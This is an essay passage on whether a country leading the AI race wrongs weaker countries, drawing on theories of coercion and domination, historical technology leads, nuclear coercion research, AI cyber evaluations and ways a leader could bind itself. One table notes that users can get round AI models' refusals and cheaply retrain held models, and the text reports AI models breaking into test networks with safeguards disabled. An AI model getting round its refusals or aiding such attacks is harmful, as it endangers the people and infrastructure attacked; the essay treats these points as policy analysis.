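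A country outside the race may earn more because of AI, but once the leader can coerce it, it makes its own decisions only as long as the leader doesn't mind. If that is a reason to worry, the country has lost something that its income doesn't measure, and selling it more AI won't make up for the loss.

### Threats and offers

Most later philosophers of coercion start from Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). Suppose the leader wants to stop the bystander from taxing its AI companies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of Nozick's account, the leader coerces the bystander if it announces that it will respond to a tax by making taxing worse for the bystander than not taxing, the bystander believes this, and the bystander drops the tax at least partly to avoid the response.

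The leader in the example hasn't coerced anybody, because it hasn't demanded anything. The bystander can complain only that the leader has coercive power, the ability to get its way by threats. It therefore matters which of the leader's possible demands would be threats.

A robber who tells a woman to hand over her purse or get hurt is making a threat, because refusing would leave her worse off than on an ordinary day. A travel agent who tells her to pay or go without a holiday is making an offer, since most ordinary days don't include a holiday anyway. The wording doesn't settle which it is, because "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company selling a life-saving drug.

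Telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline. Nozick used the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other, and calling it a threat seems right.

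*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20. One day he says he will sell it only if the addict also does something disagreeable for him. Nozick thinks this is a threat too, although nobody believes that dealers owe addicts drugs. When the usual course of events differs from the morally expected one, Nozick compares the proposal with whichever of the two the recipient would prefer.

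"Drop the tax or lose access to our AI" sounds a lot like the dealer's proposal. If the leader has supplied the bystander for five years, the bystander expects the supply to continue, so by Nozick's rule the leader is making a threat. But this rule seems to count too many proposals as threats. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, but is only making them a poorer offer.

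Frankfurt suggests asking how the other person would fare without the proposer's contribution. The bystander would have had 110 without the leader. If losing access would return it to 110, the leader has made a poor offer. If it has come to depend on the leader's AI and would now fall to 100, the leader has made a threat.

In *Coercion* (1987), the standard work on the subject, Alan Wertheimer argues that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than she has a right to be. The threat coerces her if she also has no reasonable alternative to giving in. So "comply or lose access" is a threat if the bystander has a claim to the supply, such as a treaty guaranteeing it, and otherwise is only a hard bargain. Even if the leader is breaking a treaty, it isn't coercing a bystander that could switch to a slightly worse Chinese model.

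The entitlement baseline was a poor test of harm, but it works better for coercion. Accusing the leader of coercion means accusing it of a wrong, so the accuser should be able to say which right the leader is threatening to violate.

A leader can also make its offers hard to refuse by removing the alternatives. David Zimmerman imagines a destitute man on an island where the only possible employer offers him just enough to live on. If the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive, because without the interference the man could have left. The Encyclopedia suggests that the employer coerces the man by stopping the boats rather than by making the offer, which seems right. A leader that blocked a Korean supplier and then offered the bystander its own AI on harsh terms would be like this employer.

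Joan McGregor thinks it doesn't matter how the stronger side got its advantage. In her view, bargaining becomes coercive when the weaker side has nobody else to deal with, the stronger side can influence whether something very bad happens to the weaker side, and the stronger side exploits this. The first two conditions are already met if the bystander depends on the leader's AI to keep attackers out of its water system.

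A country is clearly entitled not to have a foreign government wreck its power stations, though people can reasonably disagree about whether it is entitled to keep buying AI. "Drop the tax or we will black out your capital" is therefore a threat, and if the country leading the race could carry it out, it has coercive power whether or not it is obliged to keep selling AI to its customers.

### A neighbour that grows too strong

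In *Defense of Person and Property*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on war, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argues that a state may not attack a neighbour because it fears the neighbour's growing strength. Such a war might be expedient, but it wouldn't be just. Nobody can be completely safe, he writes, and a nervous state should rely on providence and defensive precautions. To justify war, the state must be morally certain that its neighbour has "not only Forces sufficient, but a full Intention to injure us," in the translation quoted in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*.

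In another chapter, *On the Unjust Causes of War*, Grotius says that even a new fortress across the border doesn't justify war, since the worried state can build a fortress of its own. That advice is less helpful to a country that can't build anything comparable to what it fears.

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argues in *The Law of Nations* (1758) that a neighbour's growth alone never justifies an attack. He reasons that a state may go to war only over an injury that another state has done or threatens to do, and that power threatens injury only when the state that holds it also has the will to do harm. Vattel adds that a state which grows strong by governing itself well does its duty to itself and breaks no duty to others. These arguments would give a country that leads in AI a strong defence.

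But Vattel allows neighbours to act on early signs that a state intends to oppress them, because states that can oppress others with impunity often want to. If a state has shown injustice, greed, pride or ambition, its neighbours may demand guarantees, and if it hesitates to give them, they may stop it by force. The more likely and serious the harm, the stronger their right to act. He compares their position to that of someone who meets a stranger in a forest, sees him level a musket, and doesn't have to let him fire to find out what he intends.

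By this standard, a leader whose official aim is global dominance has given its neighbours some reason to ask for guarantees. Vattel's own historical example gives reason to doubt that they could go further. The great powers of Europe were so afraid of Louis XIV that they fought for more than a decade to keep his grandson off the throne of Spain. The grandson stayed on the throne, and Vattel concedes that "their policy was too suspicious."

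A country can also be wrong to trust a more powerful one. Vattel thought England's wealth and fleets threatened nobody's liberty, because the country seemed "cured of the rage for conquest." He published this the year after the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey.

A benevolent leader has done nothing wrong on Vattel's view, though he would still want its neighbours to take precautions. He recommends that weaker states form alliances and give one another better terms of trade than they give the power they fear. It has no just cause for complaint, he says, because everyone is free to grant favours as they please. (The leader could say the same about its AI.)

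A weak but hostile neighbour, such as one that has sworn to seize a fishing ground but has only ten patrol boats, has the will to do harm but lacks most of the power. Vattel would let the bystander prepare, but he thinks a state that stands to lose only a little should wait until it is certain of the threat. He isn't troubled by an alliance strong enough to crush anybody if its members are weak states that need each other. He is more suspicious of two states that unite when each could have defended itself alone, because he thinks they probably want to dominate others. An alliance joined by a country leading in AI could reasonably raise the same suspicion, since that country would hardly need it for protection.

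For Grotius and Vattel, then, the comparison with fair competition holds as long as the leader only grows stronger, because gaining the power to coerce others doesn't in itself wrong them. For Grotius the comparison fails when the leader is almost certain to attack, and for Vattel it can fail earlier, when the leader has shown that it is unjust or wants to rule others.

Both men were asking when a state may start a war, but a country can have a reasonable complaint that falls far short of justifying one. A woman whose neighbour keeps a loaded rifle pointed at her kitchen window may not shoot him, but she can ask him to point it somewhere else. Waiting for clear signs of bad intent also works badly if the lead is decisive, and Vattel himself asked whether we should wait to defend ourselves until we have lost the means to do so.

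### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks the power to coerce can be objectionable even if its holder means well. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he needs the master's permission for everything he does. Pettit calls being subject to another's power to interfere at will "domination" and treats it as a loss of freedom. Interference, as Pettit (2026, in *Domination and Subordination*) uses the term, includes removing one of someone's options, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

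Applied to the bystander, the argument runs as follows:

1. A country is free in its decisions only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere in them.
2. Goodwill doesn't control a power, because whoever holds the power can stop being kind.
3. The leader could interfere in the bystander's decisions at will, and only its goodwill holds it back.
4. So the bystander isn't free, although the leader has never interfered.

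In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gives the example of the American colonies in the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on printed paper, but declared in a second act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. Pettit says Parliament was still the boss, even if for the moment it was a "kindly boss". The colonists objected to Parliament's claim to that right as well as to the tax. Similarly, when the American government ended its June 2026 order, it restored access but kept the power to withdraw it.

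Pettit's *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) extends the idea of non-domination from individuals to peoples, and argues that they should enjoy it in their relations with other states and international bodies. Lovett and Pettit's *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) offers a rough "eyeball test" for individuals, under which people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without reason to fear or defer to them.

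The rich bystander would probably fail a version of this test. Its finance ministry drafts a tax on foreign AI companies, and somebody asks how the leading country will react. The next draft exempts the largest companies. A year later, the ministry doesn't draft a tax at all. The leading country has never mentioned the tax, and its ambassador may believe that the two countries are equals.

Pettit holds that only states which represent their people have a valid claim not to be dominated from outside. On that view, a dictatorship that lost the race would have no valid objection to the winner's power over it. Dorothea Gädeke disputes Pettit's view in *The Domination of States* (2016), and she seems right. Even if the dictator deserves no sympathy, a foreign power would now dominate the people who live there, as their own ruler already does.

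On Pettit's view, the benevolent leader clearly dominates the bystander. The neighbour with ten patrol boats is far more likely to do some damage this year, but it has power over one fishing ground at most. It therefore dominates the bystander much less, or not at all if the bystander's navy can chase the boats off.

Alliances raise further problems. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. None is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could do so together. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, since only their goodwill protects him and he would be wise to keep them happy. But everyone who lives among other people is in this position, because some group could always combine against them. If that is domination, nobody, not even a king or a general, can ever be free of it.

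Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has the power to interfere only if its members are equipped to act together. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people who live nearby could overpower her. Two neighbors who both want to attack her can't do so together unless each knows what the other wants and both know of a plan, such as a time and place to meet. Two strangers usually lack this knowledge, and finding out is risky because most people would be horrified to be asked. Members of a gang already have this knowledge, so the gang can dominate her.

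This reply works for joggers but doesn't help much with states. A military alliance has a headquarters, joint plans and regular exercises, so its members know how to act together. NATO could have overwhelmed most small countries long before large language models existed. If power of that kind is domination, many bystanders were dominated before the race began, and the race has only changed who dominates them.

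Pettit could answer that domination comes in degrees, which most writers accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An alliance of about thirty governments that must all agree is much harder to turn against anybody than a single government with its own AI. This is a good answer, but it makes the amount of domination depend partly on how hard the power is to use, which brings Pettit closer to critics who care about how likely it is to be used.

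The philosopher Niko Kolodny has suggested another way to distinguish the leader from the alliance, though he doesn't endorse it. Under this test, which Simpson calls "Can Do", a party is able to interfere if it could do so when it alone decided to and everybody else's intentions stayed the same. The leader meets that condition, but a single member of the alliance doesn't. Simpson objects that the test leaves out powers people hold together. If only a human chain can reach a swimmer in trouble, no one on the beach can save him alone, but it would be odd to tell him that nobody can save him.

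Pettit reports that Kolodny shares much of the republican outlook but wants to condemn a related evil instead of domination. In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Icardi (2025) describes this evil as standing in a relation of inferiority to someone else. According to Lovett and Pettit, Kolodny thinks the powerful can avoid such a relation if they are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using their power. A leading country firmly committed to leaving others alone might therefore satisfy Kolodny, though it would never satisfy Pettit.

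Icardi defends a version of Pettit's idea of domination that she takes from Gädeke, in which someone's ability to interfere with you is domination only if it rests on a lasting inequality of power. Two people by a park could attack a jogger, but their advantage isn't lasting, because on another evening she and a friend could attack one of them. A bystander country has no such prospect against the country leading in AI. This seems to distinguish a large lead in AI from the ordinary risks of having neighbours.

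If Pettit is right, the comparison with fair competition fails as soon as a country's lead gives it a power over others that nothing outside it controls, even if it gained that lead fairly through better research and products. Winning fairly would entitle it to its customers, but not to other people's obedience. Suttle applied a similar idea to firms, though firms, unlike countries, have a government above them.

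### How likely is the leader to use its power?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer agree with Pettit that slaves of kindly masters are usually unfree, but explain it differently. They think people are unfree to the extent that others actually stop them or probably would. Carter's starting point in *Social Power and Negative Freedom* is that some kinds of power over a person reduce her freedom a great deal, others less, and others not at all. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer accept that, on their view, a slave's unfreedom depends on probabilities and contingent facts. Pettit thinks this makes unfreedom too accidental, since a slave with a sufficiently gentle master would be free.

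Carter and Kramer write about freedom, but their reasoning also applies to harm. A danger sets back someone's interests in proportion to how likely it is and how bad it would be. Vattel used almost the same formula to decide when states may defend themselves. A danger that never comes true can still do harm. A family whose house stands below a cracked dam will sleep badly and have trouble selling the house, even if the dam never bursts.

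In the made-up example, the bystander might estimate its dangers over the next ten years like this, in the same units as its income:

| Who could interfere | Chance that it does | Cost if it does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent leader | 1% | 80 | 0.8 |
| Weak, hostile neighbour | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| Standing alliance | 0.1% | 80 | 0.08 |

On these figures, the neighbour with the patrol boats is a bigger problem than the leader. The bystander also gained 20 in income by buying the leader's AI, so it is well ahead overall. If the leader elected a harsher government and the chance of coercion rose to 10%, the expected loss would be 8. The chance would have to reach 25% to cancel the whole gain. This calculation treats losing control of one's own laws as equivalent to losing income, which may be wrong, but it does explain why Canadians have generally worried less about a much stronger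 neighbour than Poles have.

The figures can mislead, since the leader may be leaving the bystander alone only because the bystander never annoys it. Suppose the chance of interference is 1% while the bystander leaves the leader's companies untaxed, but would be 40% if it taxed them. Anyone who looked only at the years without a tax would conclude that the leader was harmless.

Carter and Kramer can deal with this, because they count the combinations of things a person can do. The bystander can tax the companies, and it can keep its lights on, but there is a good chance it can't do both. It has lost that combination even if the leader has never mentioned taxes. Pettit would criticise the leader in this case too. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, observes that the two sides might reach equivalent judgements either because they describe the same thing or because they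 describe different things that tend to occur together.

If a leader wouldn't interfere whatever the bystander did, Pettit would still call the bystander dominated, while Carter and Kramer would say that it had lost nothing, or almost nothing. Carter and Kramer seem right, if one could be sure that the leader was like this and would stay that way. It is hard to say what the bystander is missing if it can pass any law it likes and the leader will never interfere.

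But nobody can be sure that a government will never interfere. The people who run it change every few years, and their successors may use its power with less restraint. Even a 1% chance of interference each year becomes a chance of about 40% over fifty years. Pettit's demand for outside controls is therefore sound advice, even if he is wrong that a perfectly reliable master would take something from his slave. The bystander's defence minister has reason to worry, and the size of the loss depends on both how long the leader's power will last and how kind the leader is today.

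On this view, there is no single point at which the leader stops being like a successful competitor. The usual defence of competition covers losses that occur because people prefer the leader's products, but not those that come from the risk of being coerced. It therefore covers nearly all the damage from better translation software, which takes customers from foreign firms without making an invasion more likely. It doesn't cover the danger from a lead in cyberweapons, which may leave everybody less safe even if foreign firms lose no money.

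### Power that nobody was looking for

A country that leads the race may say that it never wanted power over anyone, and that it built AI to repair software but the same AI turned out to be good at breaking into other people's software. A locksmith who makes a new key for his own front door and discovers that it opens every door in the street hasn't wronged his neighbours by making it. They would have much more reason to be frightened if he had spent years trying to make such a key, even if he had never used it.

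Vattel treats seeking the power to coerce others as evidence of the will to use it, while Carter and Kramer argue that seeking it makes its use more likely. Whether the leader sought this power doesn't affect whether it dominates other countries in Pettit's sense, because they depend on its goodwill either way, but it may affect how much the leader is to blame. Lovett and Pettit note that many people can share responsibility for domination. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped sustain slavery in the American South without owning anyone. Similarly, countries that supply the leader with chips and machines may share some responsibility for what it becomes able to do.

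Once the locksmith knows that his key opens his neighbours' locks, they can fairly expect him to tell them and to let them change the locks. If he refuses, or persuades the hardware shop not to serve them, he is keeping his power over them deliberately, and it no longer matters much that he got it by accident. A leading country is in the same position when other countries ask for repairs to their software or guarantees about its weapons. Its accidental power harms them if it puts them in real danger, and it wrongs them if it could reasonably remove that danger but chooses not to.

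### Can a rival complain?

A losing country's complaint is less sympathetic if it wanted the same power over its rival. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, describe the American argument for racing as the belief that the losing country "will be dominated at best" and might be destroyed. They reject the argument and compare the race to a ten-mile run in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. It may be sensible to run if you start half a mile from the finish and your opponent starts ten miles away, but two runners who start level would do better to call it off. For the same reason, they propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory that would give both countries the best systems at about the same time.

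Taking part in a contest usually means accepting the ordinary consequences of losing, but subjection to the winner is not one of them. A runner who loses a race can't complain that someone ran faster, but he can complain about being shot. Grotius thought that a people could agree to live in servitude, though he denied that anyone else could impose it on them because it supposedly suited them. A country that enters a race to avoid servitude has not agreed to it.

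A rival government that entered the race hoping to rule other countries has little standing to object when another country gains the power to rule it, but one that raced because it feared being ruled can object without contradicting itself. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since governments that want to dominate others usually say they are defending themselves. In either case, the rival's citizens have lost as much security as anybody else's, and most of them had no say in the decision to race.

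A leader that raced because it feared living under a rival's power believed that living under such power is bad even before the rival uses it. It can't then consistently tell the bystander that power does no harm until someone uses it. The leader could reply that the rival would have abused the power and that it will not. That may be true, but it is a claim about probabilities, and a country that could lose its independence if the claim is false is entitled to ask for a stronger assurance than the leader's word.

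## Have technology leaders coerced others, and can a future leader bind itself?

In the made-up example, the bystander guessed that there was a 1% chance a benevolent leader would coerce it over ten years. A cautious foreign ministry would want to know how countries with a large technological lead have treated weaker ones, and whether a leader can act in advance to make its restraint more certain.

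### Three earlier leads

In 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that British merchants had brought to sell illegally in China. The British government sent a fleet to demand compensation. The fleet was soon joined by the *Nemesis*, an East India Company iron steamer that could go up shallow rivers against wind and current. In January 1841 the *Nemesis* helped destroy about a dozen war junks near Canton in a few hours. The next year, steamers towed sailing warships up the Yangtze to the Grand Canal, which carried much of Beijing's grain. China then signed a treaty that gave Britain Hong Kong, opened five ports and promised 21 million silver dollars, partly to pay for the opium.

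China could not hit back at Britain, so the main restraints on Britain were the cost of the war and opinion at home. The House of Commons came within nine votes of censuring the government over its China policy in 1840. Britain also wanted trade more than territory and did not try to govern China.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry took four American warships, two of them steamers, into the bay below Edo (now Tokyo). He insisted on delivering a letter from the president that asked for trade, coal and decent treatment of shipwrecked sailors, and said he would return for an answer. Japanese officials knew what had happened to China, and when Perry came back in 1854 with a larger fleet, they agreed without a battle to open two ports where American ships could get supplies. They presumably didn't know that Perry's orders allowed force only in self-defence, because the president had no power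 to declare war.

The United States had a much greater lead between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It had used two against Japan, yet the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. President Truman responded by flying in food and coal. America had fewer than a dozen bombs in mid-1946, and its planners feared that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe if war broke out. Truman had also come to think the bomb was too terrible to treat as an ordinary weapon.

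America offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto punishments for cheating. Once the system was working, America would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and wanted to keep its veto. A United Nations commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

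Each side had a reasonable objection to the other's plan. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and stop its own programme while America still had bombs under Baruch's plan, while the Soviet plan required America to disarm before anyone could check what Stalin was doing. An AI leader that offers to bind itself will face the same argument about who goes first.

The bystander can't use these three cases to estimate how often technology leaders coerce others. The cases are famous because a leader did something dramatic or had an unusual chance to, and few historians write about the years in which a country with steamships left its neighbours alone. Other factors may also explain the outcomes, since Britain had better guns and a quarrel over opium as well as steamships. The cases show that a small force with a large technological lead can change the laws of a distant country, sometimes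 without a battle. They also give some support to Pettit's demand for outside controls, because the leader that faced the least danger of retaliation took the most.

### Do nuclear threats work?

In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) studied a much larger sample of 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 on which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened to use force if it refused. States made some of these demands jointly, so the sample has 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

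Threats by challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for challengers without them. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not, the success rate was 16%. After adjusting for other influences, such as conventional military strength and what was at stake, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated a 29% chance of success for a nuclear challenger and 41% for a non-nuclear one, but the difference was not statistically significant. They found no sign that nuclear weapons make threats more effective, though their results don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective either.

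Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that targets don't believe such threats. States usually make them to get something, such as territory or the release of hostages. Targets know that a nuclear weapon can't seize a city without destroying it, and that a government that destroyed one over a limited dispute would turn much of the world against itself. Despite their nuclear weapons, Britain did not persuade Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal in 1956, and the United States did not persuade North Korea to release the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968.

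Other scholars have questioned whether success rates measure power at all. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30%. If each gets its way half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong states get three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann did check whether nuclear states make demands that are harder to win, and found that only 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states. These percentages don't show how much territory each group demanded.

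H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a discussion of Sechser and Fuhrmann's work by other scholars, raises a different problem, which is that ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear weapons, and they might have had more trouble getting their way without them. Scholars also dispute the data. In another Duck of Minerva post, a researcher who wrote a rival study defends an older database of international crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85% of the entries in that database involve no coercive threat. For example, the database counts a hostage rescue in the Congo in 1964 as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although America had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union.

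Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps overlook how crises begin. A state that sees a crisis coming can stay out if it is too weak or doesn't care enough, so the states that remain tend to be well matched. A state taken by surprise has no such choice, and in that case nuclear strength should affect the outcome. Their 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, puts the overall success rate of nuclear threats at 30%. If they are right about surprise, a sudden AI breakthrough would be more useful for coercion than a lead everybody had watched grow for years.

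The study also contains little about the years when America's nuclear lead was greatest. Its list of failed threats by nuclear states includes no American threats before 1964, perhaps because America made few such threats.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is more useful for thinking about AI than their percentages. A leader with good cyberweapons could switch off a foreign port's computers for a day, then switch them back on. Few people would die, the port would remain intact, and the leader could plausibly do it over a dispute as small as a tax. The *Nemesis* was similarly useful because it could help block a canal without destroying the trade that Britain wanted. An AI leader may therefore resemble Britain in 1841 more than Truman in 1948, so the failure of nuclear threats should not reassure a bystander very much.

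### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons may be poor tools for getting concessions from other states, but they are good at protecting a government's survival. A technology leader could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other state only if it could escape nuclear retaliation.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect an AI leader to coerce others. First, AI takes over the work of AI research, so a small lead grows into one that nobody can close. The leader then uses its AI to design new weapons and build them in huge numbers. Finally, it disarms its opponents with little harm to itself, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues think that superintelligence would speed up all military invention, and that its sole owner might be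 as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The conquistadors also had the help of smallpox and thousands of local allies. Hendrycks and colleagues don't predict that anyone will get that far, because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that this reasoning requires a sudden jump in military capability, because other states could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. The new capability would also have to undermine nuclear deterrents.

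Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy doubt that it would. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about their *Foreign Affairs* article, they describe three ways to prevent retaliation. The attacker could destroy all of the victim's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles.

Submarines make the first of these very difficult. The ocean is enormous, radar hardly works under water, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. The attacker also has to find every submarine, because one can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an AI has an independent 95% chance of locating each of ten submarines, it has only about a 60% chance of locating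 all ten. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI that claimed to know where every Chinese weapon was.

James Fearon takes a similar view in a 2025 volume edited by Jim Mitre and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. But Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead could make a disarming first strike possible, and Lalwani herself accepts that very rapid progress could change the answer. Rendall and colleagues also mention a more basic doubt, that people who speculate about what a superintelligence could do to a deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

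The doubters seem right if the leader's AI improves quickly but not overnight. The attacker has to succeed against every weapon on the same day, because the defender needs only one to survive. Their argument is weaker if the AI improves suddenly, because it depends on the defender having time to respond.

Even if they are right, their argument reassures China much more than Bolivia, which has no nuclear weapons. Some countries, such as Canada and Japan, rely on American nuclear weapons, but these wouldn't protect them from threats by the United States itself. A deterrent also covers only matters important enough to risk a nuclear war over, such as a country's territory or the survival of its government. China would probably not risk one over a tax on AI companies.

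The best recent evidence concerns cyberattacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. By December the institute had built a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counted twelve successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median cost of its attacks was $168.

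The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, a set-up error gave the models some extra access, and AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping hackers. Breaking into one company is also much easier than blacking out a country, and disabling a nuclear deterrent would be harder still. But many hospitals and water companies also have nobody watching their networks at night. These results support the worry about what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance much more than the worry about a decisive strategic advantage.

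A lead in cyberweapons may not last long. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and the gap has since narrowed, though AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly. A short lead would somewhat reassure a country that fears decades of subjection, but it would still leave time for an attack that takes five hours.

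### How a leader might tie its own hands

A leader that means no harm would want others to know it, particularly if a frightened rival might attack before the lead becomes too large. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use AI to threaten their countries' survival, which they call "trampling".

To illustrate their reasoning, suppose an aggressive leader would gain 300 by coercing a rival, while a restrained leader would gain nothing. Either kind of leader would lose 100 in a war fought now, before its lead is complete. The rival can't tell which kind it faces.

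The leader might publicly promise restraint. If breaking the promise would damage its reputation by 40, an aggressive leader will make the promise, wait, and then break it for a net gain of 260. The leader might instead spend 40 upfront to show good faith. An aggressive leader will spend that too, because doing so avoids a war in which it would lose 100, and the money is gone whether or not it tramples the rival. The rival learns nothing about the leader's intentions in either case.

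The rival can believe the promise if the leader would lose at least 300 by breaking it. Even an aggressive leader would then gain nothing by trampling, so the rival no longer needs to know whether the leader is aggressive. This is close to the control on power that Pettit wants, which works whether or not the holder is kind.

Patell and Guest see two obstacles to a future leader binding itself. In what they call the "power shift problem", a penalty that looks huge today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. In the "type shift problem", a restrained government may become aggressive, or lose an election to people who already are. They discuss many possible measures with these obstacles in mind.

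| Measure | Why it might reassure others | Why they might not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | A broken promise would damage the leader's reputation | Talk is cheap, and a country that dominates everyone has less need of a reputation |
| Officials with a record of restraint | They seem less likely to order an attack | They may change, and so may the people in office |
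| AI models that have instructions to respect other countries' sovereignty | The models would refuse to help with an attack | Users can get round refusals, and anyone who holds a model can cheaply retrain it |
| Chips that block dangerous abilities | The leader's AI could not design certain weapons | The chips may take years to develop, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
| More control by Congress over secret weapons and first strikes | A president would find it harder to act alone | The law has exceptions for covert action, and an AI attack may not fit its definition of war |
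| Valuable assets in the hands of a third party | The leader would lose them if it attacked | The leader may no longer need them, or may take them back by force |
| Weapons that work only after an enemy attacks | The leader could not use them to strike first | The leader might fool their sensors or keep other weapons |
| Automatic shutdown of the leader's own data centres after a first strike | An attack would damage the attacker | The leader could build other data centres, and a false alarm would be disastrous |

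An AI attack could easily fall outside rules that legislators wrote for ordinary wars. For example, a 2014 bill in the US Congress defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. A software attack might not meet that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon.

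Handing assets to a third party is more promising, because the leader can make the penalty for attacking as large as it likes. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips. The leader could keep many of its chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked anyone. The leader would keep benefiting from the chips, so the arrangement wouldn't need an end date after which the leader could attack without losing them. But the leader would have to put enough of its computing power abroad that losing it would seriously harm it, and few governments would want to do that.

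Almost every technical measure also needs verification. Others would have to be sure that the AI systems they know about can't or won't help with an attack, and that the leader has no secret systems that would. Checking for secret systems could mean letting foreign inspectors track most of the computing power in the leader's country. The Soviet Union objected to a similar request in 1946.

Patell and Guest accept that restraint would be very hard to prove to a rival that was certain of being trampled, but they expect real rivals to be less sure. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 50% chance that America would get that advantage first if it is possible, and a 20% chance that America would then use it to trample the rival. The rival would put its overall chance of being trampled at 3%. If imperfect promises persuade it to lower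 the 20% to 10%, the overall chance falls to 1.5%, which might be enough to stop it from starting a war.

That is a good reason to try the easier measures, but the proposals offer much less to bystanders. Patell and Guest want to dissuade adversaries from attacking the United States, and Bolivia won't attack the United States whatever it believes. The promise is also limited to threats to a country's survival, so a leader could keep it and still use its cyberweapons to make a bystander drop a tax. A bystander would need a wider promise and has less to offer in return.

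### Can the leader pay the losers instead?

A leader that can't easily give up its power might still share its gains. The best-known early proposal for this is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. Under it, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's output. Making the promise early would cost little, because no company was near that level and most would never reach it.

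The clause doesn't reliably answer the losers' complaint, because what a company owes depends on how much it earns, not on what others have lost. If AI companies compete fiercely, they might take over the bystander's export markets and leave it at 95 without making enough profit to owe anything. If one company did make a fortune, the money might go to the world's poorest people, whether or not AI had made them worse off. That could be an excellent use of it, but it would not be compensation for losses.

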